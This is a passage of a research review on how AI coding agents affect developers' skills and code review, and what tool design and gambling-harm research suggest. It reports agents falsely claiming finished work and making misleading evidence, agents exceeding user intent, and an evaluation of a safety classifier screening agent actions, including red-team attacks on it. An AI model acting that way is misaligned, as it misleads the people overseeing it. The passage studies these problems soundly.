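Participants with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation ($d = 0.738$, $p = 0.010$). Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without it. However, 4.15 points is about 15% of the total. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

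The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them on their own, which probably taught them how to do so. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but finding errors is the skill that matters most for checking an agent's code.

Results within the AI group varied widely. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the group's members by how they had used the assistant.

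| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
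| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. But they chose how to use the assistant, so their scores may reflect a greater interest in learning. The four people in the bottom row came closest to the popular picture of someone who prompts again and again. They were the slowest and learned the least, but they may have sent so many requests because they were already struggling.

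Unpredictable success is unlikely to explain the low scores. Shen and Tamkin did not vary the assistant's reliability, and the assistant could produce correct code for both tasks whenever asked. The people who had it write all the code saw few or no errors. They seem to have learned less because they had little to work out for themselves.

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because agents require even less thought from the user, but they did not test this. They gave their quiz right after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would persist or whether experienced developers lose skills they already have.

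### Whether weaker skills lead to weaker checking

Most other trials also found that AI help can reduce learning. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment in which 55 students wrote programs with or without AI. Two days later, 41% of those who had used AI could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. It is unsurprising that people forget lines they didn't write, and they may still spot a mistake in a forgotten line when they see it again.

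The 2026 review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved performance at first but harmed later performance without it. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In a separate trial of 117 people, ChatGPT improved essay scores but had no detectable effect on how much they learned. Most of this research is not about coding agents, and none of the trials described here measured how well people later caught an agent's mistakes.

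Developers' own reports are mixed. In a November 2026 survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), respondents said that when they programmed with AI, they reviewed fewer pull requests, stepped through code with a debugger less often, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as they did without AI, so they may still be getting some of the practice that Shen and Tamkin's AI group missed.

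If users' skills decline, they might sensibly check less. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes contain a defect and each missed defect wastes 600 minutes. A ten-minute check that finds 70% of defects saves 21 minutes on average, so it is worth making. If a user's skills weaken until the same check finds only 30%, it saves only nine minutes, less time than it takes. She would then be right to skip it, although the code would be less safe than before. She would also lose practice that might have restored her skills.

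Programming skill seems to help users fix silent defects. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more of them than beginners did. Knowledge of the task seems to help users get an agent back on course after a visible failure. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, 15% of experts' troubled sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. An accountant could delegate all the programming and keep her knowledge of the task, but she might still miss a mistake that shows only in the code.

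## Changes to tools and review that could restore checking

Users may check too little because they don't see the defects or have stopped reading prompts that are nearly always harmless, or they may check but test the wrong thing. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. Researchers have tried few of the proposed remedies on people using coding agents.

| Remedy | What researchers have tested it on |
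|---|---|
| Independent tests and evidence of success | Coding agents, but only indirectly |
| Telling users how reliable the agent is | A related idea, in simulated vehicle missions |
| Making users commit to a judgment first | Decisions with AI advice |
| Feedback on users' own reliance | Fraction arithmetic, and a related form with a coding agent |
| Rewards for independent work | Image classification and fraction arithmetic |
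| Rotating reviewers and auditing approvals | Nothing yet |
| Automated screening of commands | Coding agents, mostly in the vendor's own tests |
| Limits, logs and rollback | Nothing yet, though developers ask for them |

### Making failures visible

A test can turn a silent defect into a visible failure, provided the agent that wrote the code did not also decide what the right answer is. For example, an accountant could supply ten past refunds with their correct balances. Suppose an agent leaves silent defects in 10 of 100 tasks and such tests expose 6 of them. The other 94 results then contain only 4 defects, and the six visible failures remind the user that the agent makes mistakes. However, somebody has to know the right answers, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some claims have no easy test.

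The agent could also attach evidence that is easy to judge. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* argues that this evidence should suit the task and the user, instead of always being unit tests or a list of changed lines. A person can quickly judge a web page's design by looking at the page. For refund code, a short table of charges, refunds and balances might be more useful to the accountant than the code.

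Evidence supplied by an agent can be misleading. Codex, for example, made Dan Luu a convincing video of a bug in an artificial environment. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. It would be safer for the program around the model to run the tests and attach the raw output.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should explain what a passed check establishes and which requirements it leaves untested. A general warning is probably too weak. Their participants had read that the automated checks covered only basic functionality, yet one still assumed the code was correct because it passed them. Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, tested this, and found the defect. A message such as "no test covers refunds" would give every user that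 kind of hint.

### Telling users how reliable the agent is

A tool could show the user how often the agent is wrong on this kind of task, but the error rate would have to be reliable. A tool that counted only visible failures would report a 98% success rate for the agent in the earlier example, whose true rate was 88%.

A model's own confidence is not a good substitute for checking its work. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that current language models cannot reliably estimate their uncertainty. Explanations of an AI's answer can also backfire, according to Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*.

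*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people use automated advice better when they can see how it was calculated. The 193 participants, mostly students, each completed 120 simulated missions. In each mission, an automated adviser recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Its advice was correct on 65% of missions for half the participants and 90% for the rest. Its errors came from leaving out a hazard, such as a thunderstorm, or miscalculating the hazard's effect. Some participants saw only the adviser's final scores, while others also saw which hazards it had included and how much each one counted.

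The extra detail made people faster and more accurate, and they found the work less demanding. With the less reliable adviser, it removed the tendency to reject good advice. With the more reliable one, people still accepted bad advice too often. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people monitored and verified this adviser less, and extra detail only helps people who look at it. The best coding agents are closer to the more reliable adviser on routine work, so the failure to stop people accepting bad advice matters more for them than the success in stopping people rejecting good advice.

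An accurate reliability display can also encourage people to check less. If it shows 95%, a user has good reason to skip checking a throwaway script, but she may rely on the same number to skip checking code that issues refunds.

### Committing to a judgment before accepting

Cognitive forcing interrupts people when they would otherwise accept an answer out of habit, and makes them think first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. A doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. An AI user might have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, or explain why the AI's could be wrong.

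The best-known test of cognitive forcing is an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) with 199 participants, which did not involve coding agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that cognitive forcing reduced but did not eliminate overreliance, while explanations did not reduce it. People tended to find the most effective versions of cognitive forcing frustrating or cumbersome. Other research has found that it can make people reject good advice.

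A coding tool should ask the user about the expected result. Before showing the finished refund code, it could ask what the balance should be after a $20 charge and a $20 refund. If the user answers zero and the code gives $20, she finds the defect even if she didn't suspect one. Asking "Have you checked this carefully?" would probably help little, because participants in the 36-person experiment nearly always did some extra checking but often checked the wrong thing. Asking about results still requires a person or program to think of the right question.

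Requiring users to answer a question before they continue may suit people who already know they are being careless. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described this carelessness as "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Such a person would learn nothing new from a warning but would at least have to stop to answer the question.

Reviewers who are required to type an answer to a question may still not think about it. Experienced reviewers could learn to enter meaningless text, and if their deadlines stay the same, time spent on routine questions leaves less for the riskiest changes. This is a reason to ask rarely. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes adjustable oversight for coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, but 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones, and two more wanted it to do so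 only when something risky or unexpected happened.

The nearest evidence from programming concerns code completion, where a tool suggests code as the programmer types. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a completion tool for students that included attention checks. Students who accepted suggestions more often did worse on the checks, and those who spent longer looking at suggestions did better. These are correlations, so they don't show that the checks made anyone more careful.

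### Feedback on one's own reliance

Users may not realise how much work they have handed to an AI until someone shows them. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online experiment with 704 UK adults. Participants did ten practice exercises in fraction arithmetic, then took a six-question test without AI. During practice, most had a chat assistant that explained how to approach an exercise but gave the complete answer only if asked.

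After each exercise, some participants received metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. It described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding next time, but it did not tell them to use the assistant less. Other participants earned points for independent work: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. A third group received both the feedback and the points.

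| Practice condition | Exercises on which people asked for the complete answer | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for independent work | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person asked for the complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half (1.51). Both effects are uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals just reach the point of no effect (0.22 to 1.00 and 0.98 to 2.33) and the tests were one-sided, as planned in advance. Averaged across the groups, test scores rose by about a third of a question. This gain brought people back to the level of those who had practised without AI, but not clearly above it.

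About as many people asked for a complete answer at least once with feedback as without it. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked for another on the next exercise 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it. Feedback did not noticeably improve people's predictions of their own test scores, so it may have interrupted a habit without giving them a better sense of their own ability.

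The experiment can't show whether feedback helps people catch errors, because it measured learning and the researchers had tuned the assistant to give correct answers. Feedback for code reviewers could follow a proposal by Yu and colleagues to show each reviewer her own approval rate over time, alongside the defects that later appeared in the code. Their study of 400 reviewers found that approvals rose with experience. A rising approval rate may only mean that the agent has improved, so reviewers also need to see the defects.

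In the 36-person experiment, participants caught far more silent defects after seeing whether their first three functions worked, though practice may explain the improvement. In real projects, such results can take weeks, and an employer could use records of them to judge staff. Reviewers who feared this might reject sound code to look careful.

### Rewards for independent work

Someone who works hard to check an AI's answer often earns nothing extra for it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe the problem with a simple model. A correct answer earns $\gamma$, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and working the answer out alone costs effort $\lambda$. If the AI is right with probability $P_{AI}$ and the person with probability $P_H$, she does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

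$$P_{AI} \geq P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}.$$

Suppose a user's gain from a right answer and loss from a wrong one add up to 10, and avoiding the effort of answering herself is worth 1 to her. She should then accept the answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time, even if she would be right 80% of the time, because her extra accuracy is worth only 0.5. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, but the choice is in her interest if she bears any loss herself. It becomes a problem when the effort is hers and the loss falls on her employer or its customers. A bonus of 1.25 for each correct independent answer (the value of the effort divided by her accuracy, 1/0.8) would remove her reason to defer to a less accurate AI.

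The researchers tested bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then accepted that answer or chose their own. One group earned 6p per correct answer. The second earned 3p per correct answer, plus another 3p if they had chosen it themselves. The third also earned 3p per correct answer, plus 6p if they had chosen it themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

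| | No bonus | Bonus on every photo | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer where people do better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Accepted the AI's answer where the AI does better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photos completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people less willing to accept the AI's answers, including good ones. People lost less good advice than it appears, because some participants chose to answer for themselves and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus, as several admitted. When every photo carried a bonus, 45% of the answers participants entered themselves matched the AI's, compared with 17% when none did, though some of these matches must have been honest agreement.

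The effects on accuracy are doubtful. Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant, but the overall differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally too small to distinguish from chance with groups of 60 people. The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental load. Multiplying accuracy by photos completed gives roughly 16 correct answers with no bonus, 17 with a bonus on every photo and 15 with the targeted bonus.

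The points in the fraction experiment worked no better. People who could earn them used the assistant on fewer exercises, but still asked for the complete answer 63% of the times they used it. They also had the lowest test scores of any group, though the effect of the points on scores was not statistically significant.

Software companies often reward output over checking, as when the company described earlier set out to double its merged pull requests. Wu and colleagues recommend that managers count supervision as part of the job and leave time for it. That seems safer than paying a bonus for every bug found, which might lead to many trivial reports.

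### Rotating reviewers and auditing approvals

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' pull requests, and having a second person inspect the code after a long run of approvals. No one has tested these ideas on reviewers of agents' code.

Rotating reviewers makes sense if they have grown used to the agent's output and stopped paying close attention. If they have instead learned what the agent does well, rotation would replace them with people who lack that knowledge. New reviewers may also know less about the project.

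An auditor can learn little from a long run of approvals without knowing how often the code is good enough to approve. If a reviewer approves 42% of submissions, ten approvals in a row would occur by chance about once in 6,000 sequences ($0.42^{10} \approx 0.0002$). If 90% of the submissions are good, a careful reviewer will approve ten in a row about a third of the time. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, so even 50 approvals in a row would occur in about one sequence in five.

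A small audit can also mislead. Suppose 10% of a careless reviewer's approvals contain a defect, compared with 3% of a careful reviewer's. An auditor who never misses a defect rereads 20 approvals from each. She will find no defects in the careless reviewer's sample 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$) and at least one in the careful reviewer's sample 46% of the time ($1-0.97^{20}$).

A team could see more clearly whether reviewers are checking code by planting a known defect, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command. The team would have to keep planted defects out of the live product, and reviewers might resent the test.

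### Signs that a user has stopped checking

A tool that could detect poor checking could interrupt users only when necessary. It should look at what users do, because overreliance is a behaviour, as Ibrahim and colleagues stress. Asking users how confident they are is unlikely to reveal poor checking, since people in the 36-person experiment were almost as confident about the silent defects they missed as about those they fixed.

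Time spent on a task and pauses in typing are possible signs that a user is checking the agent's work. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% where they missed it. Typing speed and cursor movement did not differ between these tasks, and eye movements and heart measurements were not reliable signs. People probably do their most useful checking while they read and think, which produces no keystrokes. But a pause does not always mean the user is checking, as one interviewee described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked.

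The tests a user runs are more informative than either, since participants found nearly all the defects they fixed when they tested a risk specific to the task. A tool that only counted tests would not distinguish these from reruns of the supplied example. It could instead record whether any test had exercised the code that handles refunds.

Liu and colleagues looked for similar signs in chatbot use. They planted errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded 77 people as they solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, none of which involved code. People who accepted more of the errors tended to skip the instructions and copy whole sections at once. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the error anyway. Those who relied on it less read the task first and edited what they pasted.

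The wording of review comments is a poor sign of whether a reviewer has become careless. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed 10,104 comments from the study of 400 reviewers. Vocabulary, technical detail and the share of constructive comments did not decline with experience. The approval rate changed before the amount of technical detail did, so wording would not have given an early warning. The paper's best program was right 66% of the time about whether a group of comments came from the later half of a reviewer's comments, compared with 55% for always guessing "later". Even perfect accuracy would show only that a reviewer's style had changed, not that she had become careless.

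People also work differently, so a tool would probably have to compare each user's current behaviour with their usual behaviour. These studies identify possible signs, but none tested whether acting on them improves checking.

### Replacing approvals with automated screening

The opposite strategy is to stop showing users approval prompts they no longer read. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting.

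Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that screens most actions other than reading files and editing files inside the project folder. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

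Anthropic compared the classifier with its 1,053 paid testers on the same dangerous commands. The classifier stopped 937 (89%), and the testers stopped 143. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. But this is the vendor's own comparison, and the testers had little to lose.

In an earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the cases it missed, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, later attacked the classifier with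 artificial examples. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate on these examples fell from 12% to 7%.

Screening could also make the remaining prompts worth reading. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and the classifier has the error rates from the earlier evaluation. It would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If the user reviewed only those 48, about one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 if she reviewed every action. However, she would not see the roughly two dangerous actions that the classifier let through.

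Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. Auto mode also does little about silent defects. For example, the code that ignores refunds is an ordinary edit inside the project folder, so auto mode does not screen it. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which leaves more code to review. Users may put the attention they save into that review, but nobody has measured whether they do.

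### Limits, logs and rollback

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. In two-thirds of the 175 usable answers, developers asked for more reliable work. But in 59%, they asked for autonomy with at least one of three other qualities, which the researchers labeled using one respondent's words, "bounded, observable and reversible".

| Property | Share of answers | An example |
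|---|---|---|
| Observable | 35% | A lasting record of what the agent did and why |
| Bounded | 34% | Control over what it can access, change or delete |
| Reversible | 19% | A clean way to undo every change |

Developers don't always use such features when they have them. Only 20% said they logged or audited agents' actions. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards, and they more often approved actions without close review.

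Wu and colleagues propose that agents show which files and resources an action would change before the user approves it. This would give developers something concrete to check. Having that may be why developers who inspect diffs approve risky actions less readily. The researchers also suggest that agents confirm the goal before starting, take low-risk actions without asking, ask before risky ones, and never take certain others. They present these proposals as ideas for future studies to test.

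Unlike the other remedies, rollback reduces the need for checking. In the earlier example, a ten-minute check saved 21 minutes on average because a missed defect wasted 600. If the user can undo the damage in 60 minutes, the check saves only about two minutes, less than the ten it takes, so she is right to skip it. But rollback helps only once someone notices the defect. By then, the agent may have built a dozen changes on the faulty code, and restoring the old version will not pay customers the refunds they never received.

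## Limits on sessions and spending, and what gambling rules suggest

People who are still prompting a coding agent at two in the morning need a measure that changes when they stop, whatever keeps them going, and better code review does not do that. Gambling companies and regulators have tried several such measures: enforced breaks, messages during play, limits set in advance and slower games.

The evidence for these measures is mixed. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* (McAuliffe, Edson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 86 studies and found no measure that clearly works.

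| Measure | Studies | Favourable | Mixed | No benefit, or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages during play | 41 | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| Breaks in play | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Limits set in advance | 16 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

McAuliffe and colleagues also estimated that 60% to 79% of the significant findings would recur if researchers repeated the studies exactly. For real replications, which always differ a little from the original, the estimates ranged from 10% to 58%.

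### Breaks

The best evidence on breaks comes from Norway, where the state gambling company interrupts anyone who has gambled online for an hour. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned players to breaks of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes for about a month and measured how long they stayed away after a break ended. Among players who normally came back quickly, the 15-minute break increased the time they stayed away by 1,863%, compared with 368% for the 5-minute break. These percentages are large partly because these players' usual waits were short.

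Longer breaks did not change how much people bet once they returned. Most of the effect on how long they stayed away disappeared when the company went back to 90-second breaks. Only players who had had at least ten 15-minute breaks still waited noticeably longer to return, by 60% to 66%. About 97% of players in every group kept gambling on the site, so the longer breaks did not drive customers away.

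Very short breaks seem to achieve little. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) describes a study of 7,190 players in which a 90-second break did not reduce gambling. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) reports that these players spent more over the next 24 hours than a comparison group. But the comparison group had stopped voluntarily shortly before the one-hour mark that triggered the break, so they may already have been less keen to gamble. At another company, which imposed a 60-minute break after a player's tenth deposit in a day, the share of players who then stopped gambling for the day rose from 0.1% to 45%.

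A coding tool could likewise suggest a break of 15 minutes or more after a long session. It should wait for the end of a turn, because an interruption halfway through a problem can make the user lose her place. In the Norwegian experiment, players who clicked a "logout" button during the break stayed away longest. They may have wanted to stop anyway, but the button made it easy. A coding tool could offer a similar button that saves the project, notes the next step and closes the session, so that the developer doesn't keep going for fear of forgetting where she was.

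### Messages and summaries

Messages that appear during play have a moderate effect on gambling behaviour. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation (Hedges' $g = 0.51$, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.75). This means a typical person who saw the messages behaved more cautiously than about 69% of the comparison group.

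That average can be misleading about real gambling. In one study, a website showed players a message after they had played 1,000 slot games in a row. Of 4,205 sessions that reached 1,000 games, 45 ended there (1.1%), compared with 5 of 4,220 (0.1%) before the message was introduced. Statistically, this was one of the largest effects in the review, but 99% of sessions continued. A more detailed message on the same subject ended 1.4% of sessions, and a simple one ended 0.7%.

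Messages about the player's own behaviour, such as reaching a limit she had set, worked better than general facts about odds. Messages can also backfire. Riley and colleagues describe an experiment in which people placed larger bets after being prompted to reflect on their gambling.

For a coding agent, a useful message might be "six attempts, 50 minutes, same test still failing". The user may have lost track of this, and it bears directly on whether she should send another prompt. The tool could also show how often users with that many failures eventually succeeded, which a vendor could estimate from its records. In a slot-machine experiment, players received a similar message after a set period, telling them they could no longer win the jackpot, and they slowed their betting significantly.

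Summaries of past activity have weaker support. *Personalized Feedback Interventions for Indicated Prevention of Gambling Disorder* (Smith, Free and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials in which people received feedback on their own gambling. At the first assessment, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero ($g = -0.06$, where a negative number means less gambling or harm). At the last follow-up, it was $-0.10$, which is still small. The effect was larger when a therapist delivered the feedback ($-0.18$) than when no person did ($-0.03$).

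A developer might nevertheless learn more from a monthly summary of what she built, released and still uses than a gambler learns from a gambling statement. Armin Ronacher might have had an earlier warning from a list showing that he had opened only 3 of his last 20 tools. The summary would have to leave out lines of code and number of prompts, because those figures would make a wasted month look productive.

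### Limits set in advance

People usually make better decisions about when to stop if they make them before they start, but few gamblers set limits unless someone asks them to. Riley and colleagues cite a study of almost 50,000 players in which 1.3% did. One reason is that people think limits are for those who already have a gambling problem.

Asking people to set a limit leads many more of them to set one, but may not change their gambling. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, followed 4,328 new customers of a gambling site, mostly slot players, for 90 days. The site randomly chose whether and when to ask each customer to set a deposit limit.

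| When the site asked | Customers who set a limit |
|---|---|
| During registration | 45% |
| Before the first deposit | 39% |
| After the first deposit | 22% |
| Never | 6.5% |

Customers lost about as much money whether or not the site had asked them to set a limit, even among the most active tenth. About half of those who set a limit reached it at least once, so many of the limits were low enough to matter. But 29% to 41% later raised or removed their limit, which they could do with a week's notice. Half of all customers also gambled on no more than three days, so there was little gambling for a limit to prevent.

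These results are about voluntary limits that people can change, and strict limits could work better. *'Playing to extinction'* (2025) argues that unsupported claims that limits fail have helped the gambling industry resist them. It quotes one such claim, that gamblers might set high limits and then spend more to reach them, and finds no support for it in the studies cited.

Something like this does seem to have happened to Naz Avo, though, who felt guilty about leaving his daily allowance unused. A usage cap can become a target when the vendor sets it and the user has already paid for the usage. A cap also affects only people who reach it. Broda, LaPlante and colleagues (2008) found in *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* that only 160 of 47,000 customers exceeded a betting site's deposit cap in two years, and that their gambling was slightly worse afterwards.

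Developers can set better limits for themselves based on what they want to prevent. To avoid wasting time on a task the agent can't do, they could use the earlier stopping calculation to decide in advance how many failures to allow before taking over.

To protect her sleep, she needs a set time to stop, however well the agent is doing. Bhavin Sheth told LeadDev that a "hard stop time" had helped him "a bit". He loses track of time most easily when things are working, and a rule based on failures would not stop him then.

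### Britain's rules for online slots

Britain has changed the games instead of relying on players to limit their own play. In October 2021, the Gambling Commission introduced rules for online slots, which its *Assessment of Online Games Design changes* (2023) summarises. The rules ban autoplay, which spins the reels repeatedly without further clicks. They also ban features that speed up play or give an illusion of control, and sounds or images that celebrate a return no bigger than the stake. The minimum time per spin is 2.5 seconds, according to a statement by the Commission's chief executive in About Manchester.

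Games must also show how long the player has been playing and her net position, which the law firm Harris Hagan defines as total winnings minus total losses since the session began. According to another law firm, Wiggin, later rules apply similar restrictions to other online games, including a minimum of five seconds per game and a ban on features that help people play several casino games at once.

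The Commission's assessment, published on 8 June 2023, found that after the changes a smaller share of bets were at the highest stakes and a smaller share of sessions lasted more than an hour. Players did not raise their stakes to make up for the slower spins, and surveys found no significant loss of enjoyment. The Commission calls this "some evidence" of less intense play. That wording seems fair, because overall use of online slots rose over the same period, and more casual players could have lowered the share of long sessions even if heavy players had changed nothing. Because the rules took effect together, the assessment can't show which of them mattered.

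Experiments that change one feature of a gambling game offer a little guidance. Riley and colleagues describe one in which 1,002 experienced gamblers played online roulette at normal or reduced speed. The slower group bet less money in total but played for longer. But when researchers altered slot machines in Australian venues, slower reels made no difference, while cutting the maximum bet from $10 to $1 reduced both betting and losses.

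*Offering an auto-play feature likely increases total gambling activity at online slot-machines* (Jonsson, Carlbring and Lindner, 2024) reports a test at a Swedish online casino, which added autoplay to 40 slot games and left 40 similar ones unchanged. The amount bet on the games with autoplay was 7% to 9% higher than the researchers would otherwise have expected, with no clear effect on losses. Some of the increase may have come from players who switched from the unchanged games, so the result may overstate autoplay's effect.

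Each rule has a rough counterpart in a coding tool.

| Rule for gambling | Counterpart for a coding agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time per game | A minimum wait between prompts | Turns already take minutes |
| No autoplay | No automatic retries | Working without the user is much of an agent's purpose |
| No playing several games at once | A limit on agents running in parallel | Parallel work can save time |
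| No celebration of returns at or below the stake | No cheerful message for unverified work | The tool doesn't know how long the job would have taken by hand |
| Time and net position always visible | Time, cost and failed attempts always visible | Nobody can put a figure on the value of the code so far |

The ban on misleading celebrations is the easiest to adopt. A tool could show green ticks only for work that has passed independent tests, and otherwise state what it changed and what remains untested. The slot-machine experiments by Scarfe and colleagues suggest that celebratory feedback affects how people respond to a result. Nobody has tested whether plainer messages would make developers stop sooner. They would probably do more to get developers to check the work than to get them to stop.

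### Where the comparison breaks down

Slowing down a coding agent makes little sense. A seven-minute wait is already about 170 times the legal minimum for a slot spin, and some developers still work through the night. McAuliffe and colleagues describe an experiment in which a five-second pause between bets made people stop sooner in a card game where winning became less and less likely. Being stuck on a bug the agent can't fix is similar, but a developer already has far longer than five seconds to reconsider, and she may use that time to start another agent or read email. She is more likely to need a reminder of how many attempts have failed than extra time.

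Autoplay also differs from an agent's automatic retries. The gambling industry has defended autoplay as a way for players to commit in advance to a number of spins. That argument is weak for slots, because the player loses on average and can usually watch every spin, but it is stronger for a coding agent that may try five times while its user has dinner and must then stop.

Limits also do more harm when the activity produces something useful. Slots typically return about 95% of the money bet, so a limit that prevents $100 of bets saves the player about $5 on average. A limit on prompting can save the user an evening, but it can also stop them from building useful software. This makes a blanket cap on prompts harder to justify than a cap on bets, and favours limits that apply when a task is making no progress.

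Employers are a further complication because some developers, unlike casino customers, have managers who expect them to use agents more. A developer whose company counts merged pull requests may ignore a reminder to stop, or feel that she can't risk following it.

### Who could act

Users can set a stopping time or a limit on failed attempts right away, without new software. But they have to enforce these limits themselves, when they least want to. Employers could help by not rewarding heavy use for its own sake and by making clear that they don't expect work at night, though this wouldn't help with hobby projects.

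Vendors control the screen and the default settings, and some limits already exist. In Anthropic's goal-based loops, a user can limit the number of automatic tries, but nothing stops her from starting another loop when she reaches the limit. Subscription caps also stop some people, though a daily allowance may encourage others to use all of it. Vendors that charge by usage would lose revenue if people stopped sooner. Riley and colleagues raise the same conflict of interest in gambling, where companies earn much of their revenue from people with gambling problems, and they question whether such companies should be in charge of reducing harm.

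Regulators could require changes that vendors have little reason to make, but Britain's slot rules don't cover coding tools. Extending them would be premature while nobody knows how many developers are harmed by their own persistence, or whether intermittent success is the cause. The gambling research gives some reason to prefer firm restrictions to advice. *Context matters* (2026), a review of studies on implementing gambling policies, concludes that limits on availability work, while many of those involved regard responsible-gambling messages as ineffective. However, restricting access to a tool that people need for their jobs would have much greater drawbacks than restricting access to gambling.

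A vendor could test milder measures cheaply. It could ask randomly chosen users before a task how many failed attempts they will allow, then remind them when they reach that number. The trial by Ivanova and colleagues shows why counting the people who set a limit would not be enough. The vendor would also have to measure how long tasks took (including any work done by hand), how often people worked past midnight, and whether they abandoned tasks that one more prompt would have finished.
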